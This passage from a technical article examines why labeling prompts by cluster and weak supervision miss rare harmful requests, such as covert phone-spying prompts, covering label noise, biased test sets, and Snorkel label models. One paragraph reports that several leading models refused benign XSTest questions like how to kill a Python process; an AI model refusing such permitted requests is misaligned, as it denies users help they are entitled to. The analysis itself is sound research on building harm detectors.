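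K-means doesn't readily produce such small clusters next to large ones. Xiong, Wu and Chen found in *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (2006) that it tends to make clusters of fairly uniform size, with a standard deviation roughly 0.3 to 1.0 times the average. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) illustrates this "uniform effect" with a plot in which the centers crowd together inside the largest group.

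The reason lies in the sum of squared distances that k-means tries to minimize. Separating *m* examples from the rest of a cluster of *n* lowers that sum by

*m*(*n* − *m*)/*n* · *D*²

where *D* is the distance between the centers of the two parts. For ten spying requests in a cluster of 1,000, the reduction is 9.9*D*². Cutting the cluster into two halves whose centers are a distance *d* apart lowers the sum by 250*d*². Isolating the spying requests is therefore the better split only if *D* is more than five times *d*. With enough clusters, the large groups are already in small pieces, and there is less to gain from cutting them further. Brodinova and colleagues mention one suggestion to use a quarter as many clusters as there are examples. For the 100,000 prompts, that would be 25,000 clusters and at least 25,000 judgments, close to the 25,800 needed to look for spying requests in the original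 clusters.

If the harmful type stays scattered, smaller clusters hardly help. Suppose the ten spying requests in a cluster are spread randomly through it, and the program splits the cluster into groups of three. A spying request then gets the right label only if at least one of the other two prompts in its group is also harmful. The chance of that is 1.8 percent, so the labels still miss more than 98 percent of the spying requests, even though the dataset now has about 33,000 clusters.

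Splitting clusters can make a harm easier to discover even when majority labels still miss it. If all ten harmful prompts end up in a cluster of 30, they make up a third of it instead of 1 percent. The majority label is still harmless, but ten random seeds from that cluster now have a 99 percent chance of including at least one harmful prompt. However, taking ten seeds from every cluster of 30 would require about 33,000 judgments.

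Whether examples of a harmful type fall into the same cluster or spread across many depends heavily on the embedding. In *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*, Yamada and Zhang (2025) grouped Amazon reviews with k-means and compared the clusters with the reviews' product categories and star ratings. They scored each match from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every cluster holds a single class and every class falls in a single cluster. One general-purpose embedding scored 16.7 for category but only 4.2 for rating, so reviews with the same rating were scattered almost at random among its clusters. Yamada and Zhang then asked a language model to express each review in one word in terms of a named aspect, and used the model's internal state at that point as the embedding. This raised the score for rating to as much as 34.1, which is still far from one rating per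 cluster.

Intent is an aspect of a spying request, roughly as the rating is an aspect of a review. To group texts by such aspects, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*Answer is All You Need*, 2024) train a model to embed the answer to a question about a text. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" are close together if the question is whether the writer loves animals, and farther apart if the question is which animals the writer loves. A safety project could ask whether the writer wants access to someone else's phone or accounts without that person's knowledge. This might well gather the spying requests into a few clusters, but someone has to suspect that kind of harm before writing the question. Similarly, Yamada and Zhang used labeled reviews to help choose the wording of their aspects.

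Broad questions may not be enough either, because a single category of harm can cover very different subjects. For example, *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups phishing, forged documents, market manipulation and academic dishonesty under fraud and deception.

### How this differs from random label errors

Most datasets contain some wrong labels, and classifiers often perform well despite them because random errors tend to cancel out. The errors in the example don't cancel out, so they may hurt a classifier's performance even though they make up only 1.18 percent of the labels.

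Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the standard result for random errors, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose each label is flipped with the same probability *η*, independently of everything else. A classifier *h* with true error *R*(*h*) disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or when the label is wrong and the classifier is right. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

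(1 − *η*)*R*(*h*) + *η*(1 − *R*(*h*)) = *η* + *R*(*h*)(1 − 2*η*)

As long as the random error rate *η* is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Training on those labels therefore still favors the better classifier, and more data can overcome the noise. In Diochnos's bound, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*η*)², so a random error rate of 20 percent raises it by a factor of about 2.8.

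On the 100,000 prompts, a classifier that reproduces the cluster labels has a true error of 1.18 percent, while a perfect classifier has none. If 1.18 percent of the training labels are wrong at random, the perfect classifier disagrees with 1.18 percent of them and the copying classifier with 2.33 percent, so the perfect one scores better. If the wrong labels come from the clusters instead, the perfect classifier still disagrees with 1.18 percent of them, but the copying classifier disagrees with none. Training then favors the worse classifier, and a larger dataset labeled the same way only makes this result more certain.

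Error rates for each class don show how errors are distributed within the class. In the example, 35.3 percent of harmful prompts and 0.2 percent of harmless prompts have the wrong label. A common model of label noise allows the two classes to have different error rates as long as they add up to less than 100 percent, and these add up to only 35.5 percent, but the model also requires errors to fall at random within each class. Here the error rate is zero for harmful prompts in the threat clusters and 100 percent for spying requests. Diochnos warns of a similar problem when an earlier classifier produces the labels, because the classifier may be biased on part of the data and wrong there more than half the time.

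Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, tested how concentrated errors affect a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. When they changed 20 percent of the training labels at random, the network still reached almost 100 percent accuracy. To concentrate the errors, they used k-means to divide the images of each digit into clusters, picked one cluster per digit, and gave every image in it the same wrong label. With 20 percent of labels wrong in this way, the network learned the errors and its accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

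Drory and colleagues argue that a network tends to predict the most common label among the training examples near the one it is classifying. With two possible labels and eleven neighbors, if 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, the wrong label has a majority among the neighbors only about 1 percent of the time. But if the wrong labels are all in one region, they have a majority nearly everywhere in that region. Drory and colleagues compare these concentrated errors to those of a person who labels pictures of cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat.

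*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks tolerate label errors, even unevenly distributed ones, as long as the correct label is still the most likely one by at least a small margin. The spying requests don't meet this condition, since none of their propagated labels is correct. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) cautions that testing only uniform errors can be misleading, because networks handle those easily without special measures.

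In the digit experiment, Drory and colleagues mislabeled whole clusters, whereas the spying requests are scattered among correctly labeled harmless prompts. A classifier that relied only on the embedding used for clustering might miss these requests even if every training label were right. But a classifier that uses the full text can pick up on features that the embedding barely reflects, such as whose phone it is, and could learn to recognize the requests if they were labeled correctly. Cluster labeling instead trains it on 980 spying requests marked harmless, which teaches it to treat them as acceptable.

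Automatic cleaning can make this worse. Many cleaning methods train classifiers on part of the data and remove examples whose labels don't match the predictions. If the project kept its judgments on 258 seeds per cluster, about 253 spying requests would have the correct label and 727 the wrong one, so the 253 would look like the errors to a cleaning program. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011, first published in 1999) describes the general danger that a rare exception can look like a mislabeled example. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on 19 datasets and found that they usually removed examples from the smaller class more aggressively. In most cases, the methods also did worse on errors made by labeling rules than on random errors.

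### When the test set has the same labels

If developers label the whole dataset by cluster and then set part of it aside for testing, the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. The test therefore won't expose a detector that misses a third of all harm.

In the example, the cluster labels mark 2,000 prompts as harmful, of which 1,800 are. A perfect detector flags all 2,780 harmful prompts, but only 1,800 of those are labeled harmful, so its measured precision is 64.7 percent. It doesn't flag the 200 harmless prompts in the threat clusters, which are labeled harmful, so its measured recall is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 percent. A detector that copies the cluster labels scores 100 percent on both measures. The table adds a third detector, which copies the cluster labels but also flags half of the spying requests.

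| Detector | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 64.7% | 90% |
| Copies the cluster labels | 90% | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies them and catches half of the spying requests | 92.0% | 82.4% | 80.3% | 100% |

Each spying request that a detector catches counts as a false alarm. Suppose a team has a detector that copies the labels, and improves it to catch half of the spying requests. Its measured precision would fall by almost 20 points, with no gain in measured recall. The team would probably conclude that the change had made the detector too sensitive, and undo it. Random errors in the test set would be less harmful because, although they would also lower the perfect detector's measured accuracy, it would still rank first on average.

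Brodley and Friedl warned that if the same mechanism labeled all the data, high accuracy on this kind of held-out test may mean only that the classifier has fitted the systematic errors well. George and colleagues observed a related effect when they used held-out data to decide how many suspicious examples to remove from a training set. With correct held-out labels, removing examples improved the final classifier most of the time. When the held-out labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels, "what is actually noise does not look like noise", as they put it, so there was no improvement, and the setting that scored best was usually to remove nothing.

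## Controlled experiments on labeling by cluster

A test set labeled by cluster can't reveal the method's errors, so researchers test the method on data in which every example already has its own label. They hide most of those labels, assign new ones by cluster, and compare the two. In the two most successful experiments on text, researchers labeled thousands of examples with few errors, using about 500 judgments or fewer. But in both, more than half of the examples belonged to the class the researchers wanted to find. Experiments with rarer classes, or with harmless examples that closely resemble the target class, had more mixed results.

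### Abusive messages at Amazon

Dimitriadou and colleagues used messages that buyers sent to Amazon sellers in 2018. The starting labels came from April, and the roughly 150,000 messages to be labeled came from September. The researchers described each message with 308 numbers, of which 300 came from a text-embedding model and eight recorded facts about the message and its sender, such as the age of the buyer's account and whether the buyer had ordered anything in the past year. Such facts can separate two messages with nearly the same wording, but a team that has only the text of a prompt can't use them.

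The method starts with two clusters and adds more until either purity among the already labeled messages reaches a target or the number of clusters that need a human label reaches a limit. In the main test, the target was 90 percent and the limit was ten. The researchers ran the test ten times, each with a different set of 500 starting labels, and a person answered an average of 3.6 further questions per run. About 98 percent of the messages marked abusive were abusive, and the method found about 95 percent of the abuse. Each human judgment provided labels for about 300 messages. With only 100 starting labels and one further question, the method still found 92.5 percent of the abuse.

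Because 71.7 percent of the messages were abusive, marking every message abusive would have given 100 percent recall and 71.7 percent precision. The harder task was to recognize the harmless messages, which made up 28 percent of the data. The published precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged only about 5 percent of them. Majority labeling would have been more likely to mislabel a much smaller class. The method used 14 clusters to reach 90 percent purity, an average of almost 11,000 messages per cluster. A type of message that made up 1 percent of the data would have had 1,500 examples, so it could have been the majority only in an unusually small cluster.

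The test set also contained a far higher share of abuse than Amazon's everyday messages. The company's filter at the time blocked 17.4 percent of messages, with 99 percent precision and 78 percent recall, which implies that about 22 percent of all messages were abusive. Amazon had trained that filter on human labels and handwritten rules, so its recall is not a result of labeling by cluster.

Because purity is misleading on imbalanced data, Dimitriadou and colleagues set the target above the share of the largest class, so the method can't stop while all the messages are still in one cluster. But this doesn't guarantee any particular level of recall on harmful messages. If 5 of the 500 starting messages are abusive, a single cluster has a purity of 99 percent, so the target must be higher. The method can reach 99.2 percent by placing one of the five in a mostly abusive cluster and leaving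 the other four among harmless messages.

If abuse occurs once in a thousand messages, a random sample of 500 messages contains none about 61 percent of the time. When that happens, purity is 100 percent for any number of clusters, and no target can be set higher.

### Anomalies in system logs

Luo and colleagues reported even fewer errors in 2025, on log lines from a large data center. When the language model GPT-4o judged five lines in each of their 15 clusters, fewer than five of the 5,000 propagated labels were wrong. The researchers repeated the test with different amounts of data, and errors stayed very low except in a run with about 1,000 lines, where they jumped. The researchers attribute the jump to noisy cluster assignments. When they used the correct label of the most central line instead of the model's votes, the number of errors was nearly the same, so the model's mistakes added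 very few errors.

This is surprising, because GPT-4o labeled only 71 to 75 percent of individual lines correctly in a preliminary test. With 75 percent accuracy on the central lines and independent errors, a majority vote over five lines would have mislabeled about one cluster in ten, or one or two of the 15. Before the main test, the researchers added examples that the model had misjudged to the prompt, which probably helped. Central lines may also be easier to judge than the average line.

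They also checked whether lines far from their cluster's center tended to be mislabeled. They reversed the label of every line beyond a certain distance, and tried many distances. Accuracy peaked at 99.9 percent when they reversed nothing. Most outlying lines therefore had the right label, although a few wrong ones among them would not have changed this result.

Luo and colleagues note that a low anomaly rate can make models miss anomalies, while a high one can make the task artificially easy. They tested their finished classifier on sets with about 20 and 40 percent anomalies, but the data they labeled by cluster always contained at least 60 percent. If only four of the 5,000 lines had been anomalies, labeling every line normal would also have produced fewer than five errors.

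### Where a language model's judgments go wrong

In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how a language model's accuracy varies among clusters. They chose seeds near cluster centers because earlier work, which they cite, found models most accurate there. Central seeds can therefore lead a team to overestimate its labeler's accuracy.

For their own measurements, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo assign topics to academic papers and web pages from five public collections. They sorted each collection into twice as many clusters as it had topics. In one collection, the model correctly labeled 64.7 percent of the papers about databases, but the rate ranged from 21.6 to 81.0 percent across clusters. Accuracy varied among clusters in all five collections, though only slightly in one. To check whether the clustering itself had created this pattern, the researchers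 repeated the analysis on artificial errors that depended only on the topic, and the pattern disappeared.

Voting among several seeds doesn't correct this kind of error. If a model judges five database papers with an accuracy of 21.6 percent, the right label wins a majority only about 7 percent of the time, and adding seeds makes that less likely. Disguised harmful requests could cause the same problem if the model misreads most of the examples in a cluster for the same reason.

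The clusters were also much less pure than those in the log experiment. Purity ranged from 63 to 80 percent, so between 20 and 37 percent of items would get the wrong label even if every cluster took its true majority label. The error rate would be higher in practice, because the model's most common answer differed from the true majority in 12 to 25 percent of clusters. Thapaliya and colleagues use the clusters to estimate how far to trust the model's labels, based on how often it gives similar items the same label, and don't label whole clusters. They acknowledge that this overestimates reliability when the model makes the same mistake on a group of neighbors.

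A repeat of the test used the newer GPT-5.4 mini, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. The newer model's errors were still uneven in two of the collections, while its labels in two others were nearly free of errors. None of the collections contained safety data, and a topic is probably easier to recognize from an embedding than harmful intent is.

### Finding a rare class and keeping its label

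In 2008, Dasgupta and Hsu tested their tree algorithm on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 400 labels, one for every 25 images, it divided the images into 50 clusters with an error of about 12 percent. It therefore mislabeled about 1,200 images, more than the 1,000 images of an average digit. The algorithm requested its later labels from clusters of easily confused digits, such as 3, 5 and 8. After a little over 2,000 labels, a method that requests labels for the images nearest the current boundary between classes produced a better classifier.

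The search for rare classes in the 43,500 records of the Shuttle data is the best evidence that clusters can help people find rare cases. When clusters guided the choice of records, 880 judgments were enough to find at least one record of every class. If people had drawn 880 records at random, they would have had only about an 11 percent chance of seeing any of the six records in the smallest class. But the experiment tested sampling, so it measured how soon someone saw the first record of each class. It did not measure how many of those six records would have had the right label after propagation.

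Sarcinelli and Marcacini's *Text2Graph* (2025) shows how many small classes can be lost when the seeds are not chosen with rare cases in mind. They had a language model label a random tenth of a collection as seeds, linked similar documents, and trained a neural network to spread the labels along the links. One collection had 2,568 financial news articles on 52 topics. In five runs, 18 of the topics never appeared among the seed labels, and another eight appeared in only one run. A topic was missing when the sample contained no articles on it or when the language model mislabeled all of those it did contain, which left the network with no label for that topic to spread.

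Using the documents with the most links as seeds, instead of random ones, raised the number of topics that never appeared from 18 to 29. This fits the concern about central seeds, since a document with many links is similar to many others. But the same change reduced the number of missing topics in two other collections, so highly connected seeds aren't always worse.

A small class isn't always labeled badly. *A Rapidly Deployable Classification System using Visual Data* (2018) used a training set of 418 images of four weed species, of which only 25 (6 percent) showed sowthistle. The method with the fewest judgments grouped the images into three clusters and labeled one central image from each. With three labels for four species, it had to mislabel every image of at least one species, yet its overall accuracy was 63 percent. The best methods needed about 34 judgments, one for every 12.3 images,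 and reached 79 percent.

One method in that study used affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically and picks a typical example from each. People labeled those examples, and the method applied each label to the whole cluster. A classifier trained on the result recognized 86 percent of the sowthistle in a separate test set, but only 56 percent of the wild oats, which had 131 training images. Rarity therefore mattered less here than whether a species looked different from the others. The sowthistle figure is imprecise because the test set had only 28 sowthistle images.

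### Harmless examples that look like the target

Benato, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Automatic Data Annotation guided by Feature Space Projection*, tested how look-alikes affect the labeling of microscope images of parasite eggs. They used graph-based propagation, so the results concern labeling by similarity in general, not cluster votes. Starting from 61 labeled images of eight species, the method labeled 98 percent of 1,176 others correctly. They then added images of fecal debris, much of which closely resembles the eggs, until debris made up about two thirds of the collection. Accuracy fell to 73 percent, even though they increased the number of starting labels in proportion.

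Another of their datasets contained images of parasite larvae and many more of debris. One method they tried labeled 88 percent of these images correctly, but a classifier trained on the labels had a kappa of only 0.12. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same type of classifier averaged 0.38 when they trained it on just the 122 images that people had labeled, a twentieth as much data, though results varied widely between runs. With a better method, 92 percent of the labels were correct and kappa rose to 0.57.

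### Whether similar texts are equally harmful

In safety data, the look-alikes are harmless prompts that share their wording with harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a widely used collection of these, including questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, a running computer program. Several leading models of the time refused to answer such questions, which the paper attributes to oversensitivity to certain words.

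More recent work builds matched versions of the same request. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, and found that models often fail to stay safe across all three even if they look safe on average. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a content filter, uses a similar idea for training. The filter's developers paired harmful prompts with "benign twins" that keep the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary, but have a legitimate purpose. They included 155,769 of these twins in the source data so that the filter couldn't rely on keywords.

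Such pairs are hard to label by cluster. If the embedding mostly reflects topic and wording, both members of a pair will probably fall into the same cluster, and one of them will get the wrong label whichever label is in the majority. A cluster containing only such pairs would be 50 percent pure.

Models trained to detect harm can now tell most of these prompts apart. A filter described in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) achieved an F1 score of 92.9 percent on XSTest, higher than much larger filters. A newer one, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reached 95.3 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the benign prompts. The text of a prompt therefore usually contains enough information to judge it. But both filters learned from labeled examples of harmful and harmless prompts,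 whereas a clustering algorithm uses only the distances between embeddings.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested those distances directly, using chatbot responses instead of prompts. The main test used two collections with human labels and kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, so that differences in topic couldn't reveal which responses were safe. Kadadekar averaged the embeddings of the safe responses and scored the other responses by their similarity to that average. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

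With four embedding models, AUC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545. In one test on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the safe response was closer to the safe average in only 48.3 percent of pairs. Scoring responses by length alone did better than this method on one collection and about as well on the other.

The embeddings did contain some information about safety, but finding it required labels for both safe and unsafe responses. Kadadekar also averaged the unsafe responses and scored each response by how far it lay along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. This raised AUC to between 0.588 and 0.738, and the safe response now scored higher in 73.1 percent of the pairs. A simple classifier trained on the individual labels reached an AUC of 0.632 to 0.843. The effect of safety on the embeddings was small compared with that of everything else that varied among the responses.

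This is a reason for caution about labeling by cluster, since k-means also assigns examples by their distance from an average. But the evidence is indirect, because Kadadekar used one average for all safe responses, and a clustering with hundreds of centers could pick up local differences that a single average misses.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt to differ in their embeddings. It plots the embeddings of 1,024 responses that one model gave to each of three risky prompts. For two of the prompts, safe and unsafe responses formed clearly separate clusters. For the third, they overlapped more, but unsafe responses were still more common on one side. Unsafe answers may differ from safe ones in a different way for each prompt. If so, a team could get useful clusters from many answers to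 the same prompt, but would find it harder with a mixed collection in which most prompts appear once.

In mixed collections, clusters tend to form around subject matter. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered prompts from several safety tests into six groups that corresponded to topics such as criminal planning and controlled substances. GPT-4 named each group based on four of its prompts. It could answer "Other" for anything that didn't fit the list of categories, but never did. Because the prompts all came from safety tests, the experiment couldn't show whether a question about drug safety would be grouped with requests to buy drugs.

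Sarcinelli and Marcacini's results also suggest that similarity between texts is a better guide to their topic than to their other qualities. In classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, spreading labels between similar reviews did worse than training a small language model on the sampled labels. This was true even when the spreading started from correct labels and the language model was trained on another model's imperfect ones.

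### What changes at a prevalence of 1 percent

Harmful examples can be scarce even in data that researchers collect to study harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven language models. More than half of the prompts were labeled malicious, yet only 1,535 of the 41,944 responses (3.7 percent) were harmful. These came from 509 prompts, an average of three harmful responses out of seven for each of those prompts. If a team grouped the responses by prompt and labeled each group by majority vote, a group would need four harmful responses to be labeled harmful. Most of the 509 prompts produced harmful responses from only a few of the models, so the vote would mislabel many harmful responses as harmless, even though each group covered only one prompt.

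A rough calculation suggests how the Amazon result might change if abuse were less common. The clusters that the method labeled abusive were about 98 percent abusive on average. The next table shows what would happen to one of these clusters if abusive messages became scarcer at the same rate everywhere, while the harmless messages and the cluster boundaries stayed the same.

| Abusive share of all messages | Abusive share of the cluster | Majority label |
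|---|---|---|
| 71.7% (the test set) | 98% | Abusive |
| 22% (the estimate for all messages) | 85% | Abusive |
| 5% | 50.4% | Abusive |
| 1% | 16% | Harmless |
| 0.1% | 2% | Harmless |

At a prevalence of 1 percent, only clusters that were more than 99.6 percent abusive in the original test would still be labeled abusive. The published figures don't show how many clusters were that pure. In practice, the cluster boundaries would also move, and a team could use more clusters, so the result could be better. But a recall of 95 percent at a prevalence of 71.7 percent is a poor guide to recall at 1 percent.

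Kadadekar's work includes a similar effect of prevalence. To avoid having to label unsafe responses, one can compare the average of the known safe responses with the average of a large unlabeled mixture. If *μ*ₛ is the average embedding of safe responses, *μ*ᵤ that of unsafe ones, *μ*ₘ that of the mixture, and *π* the share of the mixture that is unsafe, then

*μ*ₛ − *μ*ₘ = *π*(*μ*ₛ − *μ*ᵤ)

The difference points in the right direction, but its size is proportional to the prevalence, *π*. At a prevalence of 5 percent, it is a twentieth of the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, and chance differences between samples can easily hide it. In the experiment, this method performed much worse when 5 percent of the mixture was unsafe. Using between 80 and 634 labeled unsafe responses recovered most of the lost performance, but teams lack such labels for rare harms.

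The Amazon data would allow a direct test. Researchers could keep the 42,000 or so harmless messages, choose about 430 of the abusive ones at random, and run the method again at a prevalence of 1 percent. That sample would let them measure recall to within about five percentage points. They would also need to report results separately for each type of abuse, because a random selection would still consist mainly of the most common types. Neither Dimitriadou and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report such a test.

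## Evidence from weak supervision and data programming

Weak supervision builds training labels from imperfect sources that take little effort to use, such as hand-written rules, instead of having people judge each example. As in cluster-level labeling, a person can label thousands of examples with one decision. Researchers have tested weak supervision on several datasets in which the target class was rare, with mixed results. It can find rare types well when an expert writes rules for each of them. But the usual way of combining rules assumes that a rule's accuracy doesn't vary across the dataset. If several rules fail on the same rare harm, nearly every example of it can get the wrong label, with very high confidence.

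### Labeling functions

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form of weak supervision most relevant here. People write labeling functions, which are rules or small programs that each vote on an example's label or abstain. A function's coverage is the share of examples it votes on. For the phone prompts, one function might vote harmful if a prompt contains the words "without her knowing" and abstain otherwise. Another might vote harmless if the prompt is about a dead battery. A function can also look up information in a database or return an existing classifier's label.

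A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described software that carries out the method in three stages. First, users write labeling functions. Then a label model estimates each function's accuracy and combines their votes into a probability for each example. Finally, a classifier trains on these probabilities.

Writing labeling functions instead of labeling by hand can save a lot of labor. At a workshop, 14 biomedical researchers spent about seven hours learning to write these functions and writing ones that find married couples in news articles. Classifiers trained on the results had an average F1 score of 30.4 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for classifiers trained on about 2,500 hand labels, which would take seven hours to produce at ten seconds each.

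### How agreement reveals accuracy

Without true labels, nobody can count how often a function is right. The label model works it out from how often the functions agree with each other. In the simplest version, function *i* votes with probability *β*ᵢ, and its vote is right with probability *α*ᵢ. The functions make their errors independently, and the two classes are equally common. The probability of seeing a set of votes Λ together with a true label *Y* is then

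*μ*(Λ, *Y*) = ½ ∏ᵢ [ *β*ᵢ*α*ᵢ **1**{Λᵢ = *Y*} + *β*ᵢ(1 − *α*ᵢ) **1**{Λᵢ = −*Y*} + (1 − *β*ᵢ) **1**{Λᵢ = 0} ]

where the labels are +1 and −1, a vote of 0 is an abstention, and **1**{ } equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Only one of the three terms applies to each function, depending on whether its vote is right, wrong or missing. The label model chooses the values of *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ that make the observed votes most likely. Because the true label is unknown, it adds the probabilities for *Y* = +1 and *Y* = −1.

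With three functions, there is a shortcut, which Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, use in their own label model. Let *a*ᵢ = 2*α*ᵢ − 1, so that *a*ᵢ is 1 for a function that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the share of examples on which functions *i* and *j* agree minus the share on which they disagree, counting only examples on which both vote. If the errors are independent, *E*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ, and therefore

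|*a*₁| = √( *E*₁₂*E*₁₃ / *E*₂₃ )

Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of examples, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three values of *E* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. These give *a*₁ = 0.8, so function 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80 percent for function 2 and 70 percent for function 3.

The formula gives the size of *a*₁ but not its sign. Functions that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as functions that were right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. Label models therefore have to assume that all or most of the functions do better than chance.

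Once the model has its estimates, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its label by *α*/(1 − *α*). That factor is 9 for the function that is right 90 percent of the time, 4 for the one at 80 percent and about 2.33 for the one at 70 percent. If the two weaker functions both vote against the strongest, they narrowly outweigh it, because their combined factor is 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3.

Ratner and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that, under certain conditions, the classifier's error falls with the amount of unlabeled data at the same rate as it would with hand-labeled data, even with a fixed number of functions. One condition is that, given the votes, the example's other features provide no further information about its label. A rare harm can easily break this condition. Even if every function votes harmless on a prompt, a request in it for access to a partner's phone should still change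 the label. More unlabeled data doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimates of overall accuracy more precise.

A label model can also overestimate the accuracy of functions that share their mistakes. The Snorkel paper gives an extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99 percent of the time. A label model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the five identical functions at 100 percent and that of the five good ones at 50 percent, because it infers accuracy from agreement. Snorkel tries to prevent this by searching the votes for correlated pairs of functions and adding a term to the model for each pair.

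### Clusters as labeling functions

A labeled cluster is a simple labeling function that assigns the same label to every example in the cluster and abstains on the rest of the dataset. Cluster-level labeling and data programming both apply one human decision to many examples, whether that decision is a judgment on a few seeds or a rule about a phrase.

Labeling functions can overlap and disagree. If one function votes harmless on a spying request because it mentions a phone, another can vote harmful because it contains "without her knowing". Clusters don't overlap, so no two vote on the same example, and a label model has no agreement from which to estimate their accuracy. The only way to check a cluster's label is to judge more of its members.

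A team could create overlap by clustering the same prompts several times with different embeddings and treating each result as a separate source of votes. This would help if the embeddings led to different mistakes. If they all mostly reflected subject matter, every clustering would group the spying requests with harmless phone prompts, and the votes would reinforce the same error, as with the five identical functions.

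Another advantage of labeling functions is that they can abstain, whereas cluster labels usually cover every example, including the spying requests that they mark as harmless. One test of Snorkel included a sentence about a patient who showed symptoms of a disease after receiving magnesium. None of the 33 functions voted on whether the magnesium had caused the disease, but the classifier had learned from sentences on which the functions did vote, and it correctly marked a causal link.

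### When functions fail on the same slice

The label model above assumes that each function has one accuracy for the whole dataset, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most common assumption in weak supervision. This assumption causes problems when a slice (a subset of examples that share a characteristic) has a very different error rate from the rest.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 prompts are spying requests, and three labeling functions vote on every prompt. Each function is right on 95 percent of the other prompts but on only 10 percent of the spying requests, perhaps because all three depend on threatening language. The overall accuracy of each function is

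0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933

or 93.3 percent. Suppose the label model uses this figure, treats the votes as independent and gives both labels the same probability before seeing any votes. Each vote then multiplies the odds by 0.933/0.067, or about 14. If all three functions vote harmless, the odds are about 2,700 to 1, so the model is 99.96 percent confident that the prompt is harmless.

That confidence is reasonable for most prompts. But if the functions also err independently within the slice, all three vote harmless on 73 percent of the spying requests and harmful on only 0.1 percent.

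| | Other prompts | Spying requests | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each function | 95% | 10% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy of the three combined | 99.3% | 2.8% | 97.3% |

Combining the functions raises total accuracy by four points but makes the labels in the slice worse, with 1,944 of the 2,000 spying requests labeled harmless. Replacing the even starting odds with realistic ones would not help, because harm is rare and the model would assign these prompts an even higher probability of being harmless.

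The label model would also overestimate the functions' accuracy. They often agree on the spying requests because they make the same mistake, and the model treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy. The three-function formula estimates their accuracy at 94.9 percent, when it is actually 93.3 percent.

Adding an accurate function may not fix this. Suppose someone writes a fourth function that votes only on spying requests and is right on 95 percent of them. To overturn three harmless votes, it would need an estimated accuracy above 99.96 percent. But it disagrees with the other functions on most of the prompts where it votes, so the same formula, with the sign chosen to fit these disagreements, puts its accuracy at about 10 percent. The label model would then count its correct votes as further evidence that the requests are harmless. A model that doesn't allow for functions worse than chance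 would more likely ignore those votes. Either way, the team would do better to apply the fourth function as an exception that overrides the others.

### Recall in the Snorkel tests

Real labeling functions abstain and differ in accuracy, so their results can be better or worse than in this example. Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on four tasks that each involved finding a certain kind of statement in text, and measured recall on separate test sets.

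| Statements to find | Share of positives | Recall of the label model | Recall of the final classifier | Recall with hand-labeled training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 4.1% | 21.6% | 39.2% | Not tested |
| Married couples in news articles | 8.3% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 24.6% | 30.4% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| Location and level of pain in health records | 36.8% | 72.9% | 82.6% | Not tested |

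On the rarest class, the label model missed almost four fifths of the positives, and the final classifier still missed three fifths. Precision was much higher, at 87 percent for the classifier. The low recall is consistent with how few votes each candidate statement received, 1.2 on average.

Rarity doesn't explain all of the differences, since recall was much higher for married couples than for chemical causes of disease, which were more common. Hand-labeled data gave only slightly better recall on the two tasks where it was available, so much of what weak supervision missed on those tasks was probably hard for the classifier to learn from any labels. The figures cover each class as a whole, so the functions could have missed every statement of a certain type without the figures showing it.

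### Toxic comments about different groups

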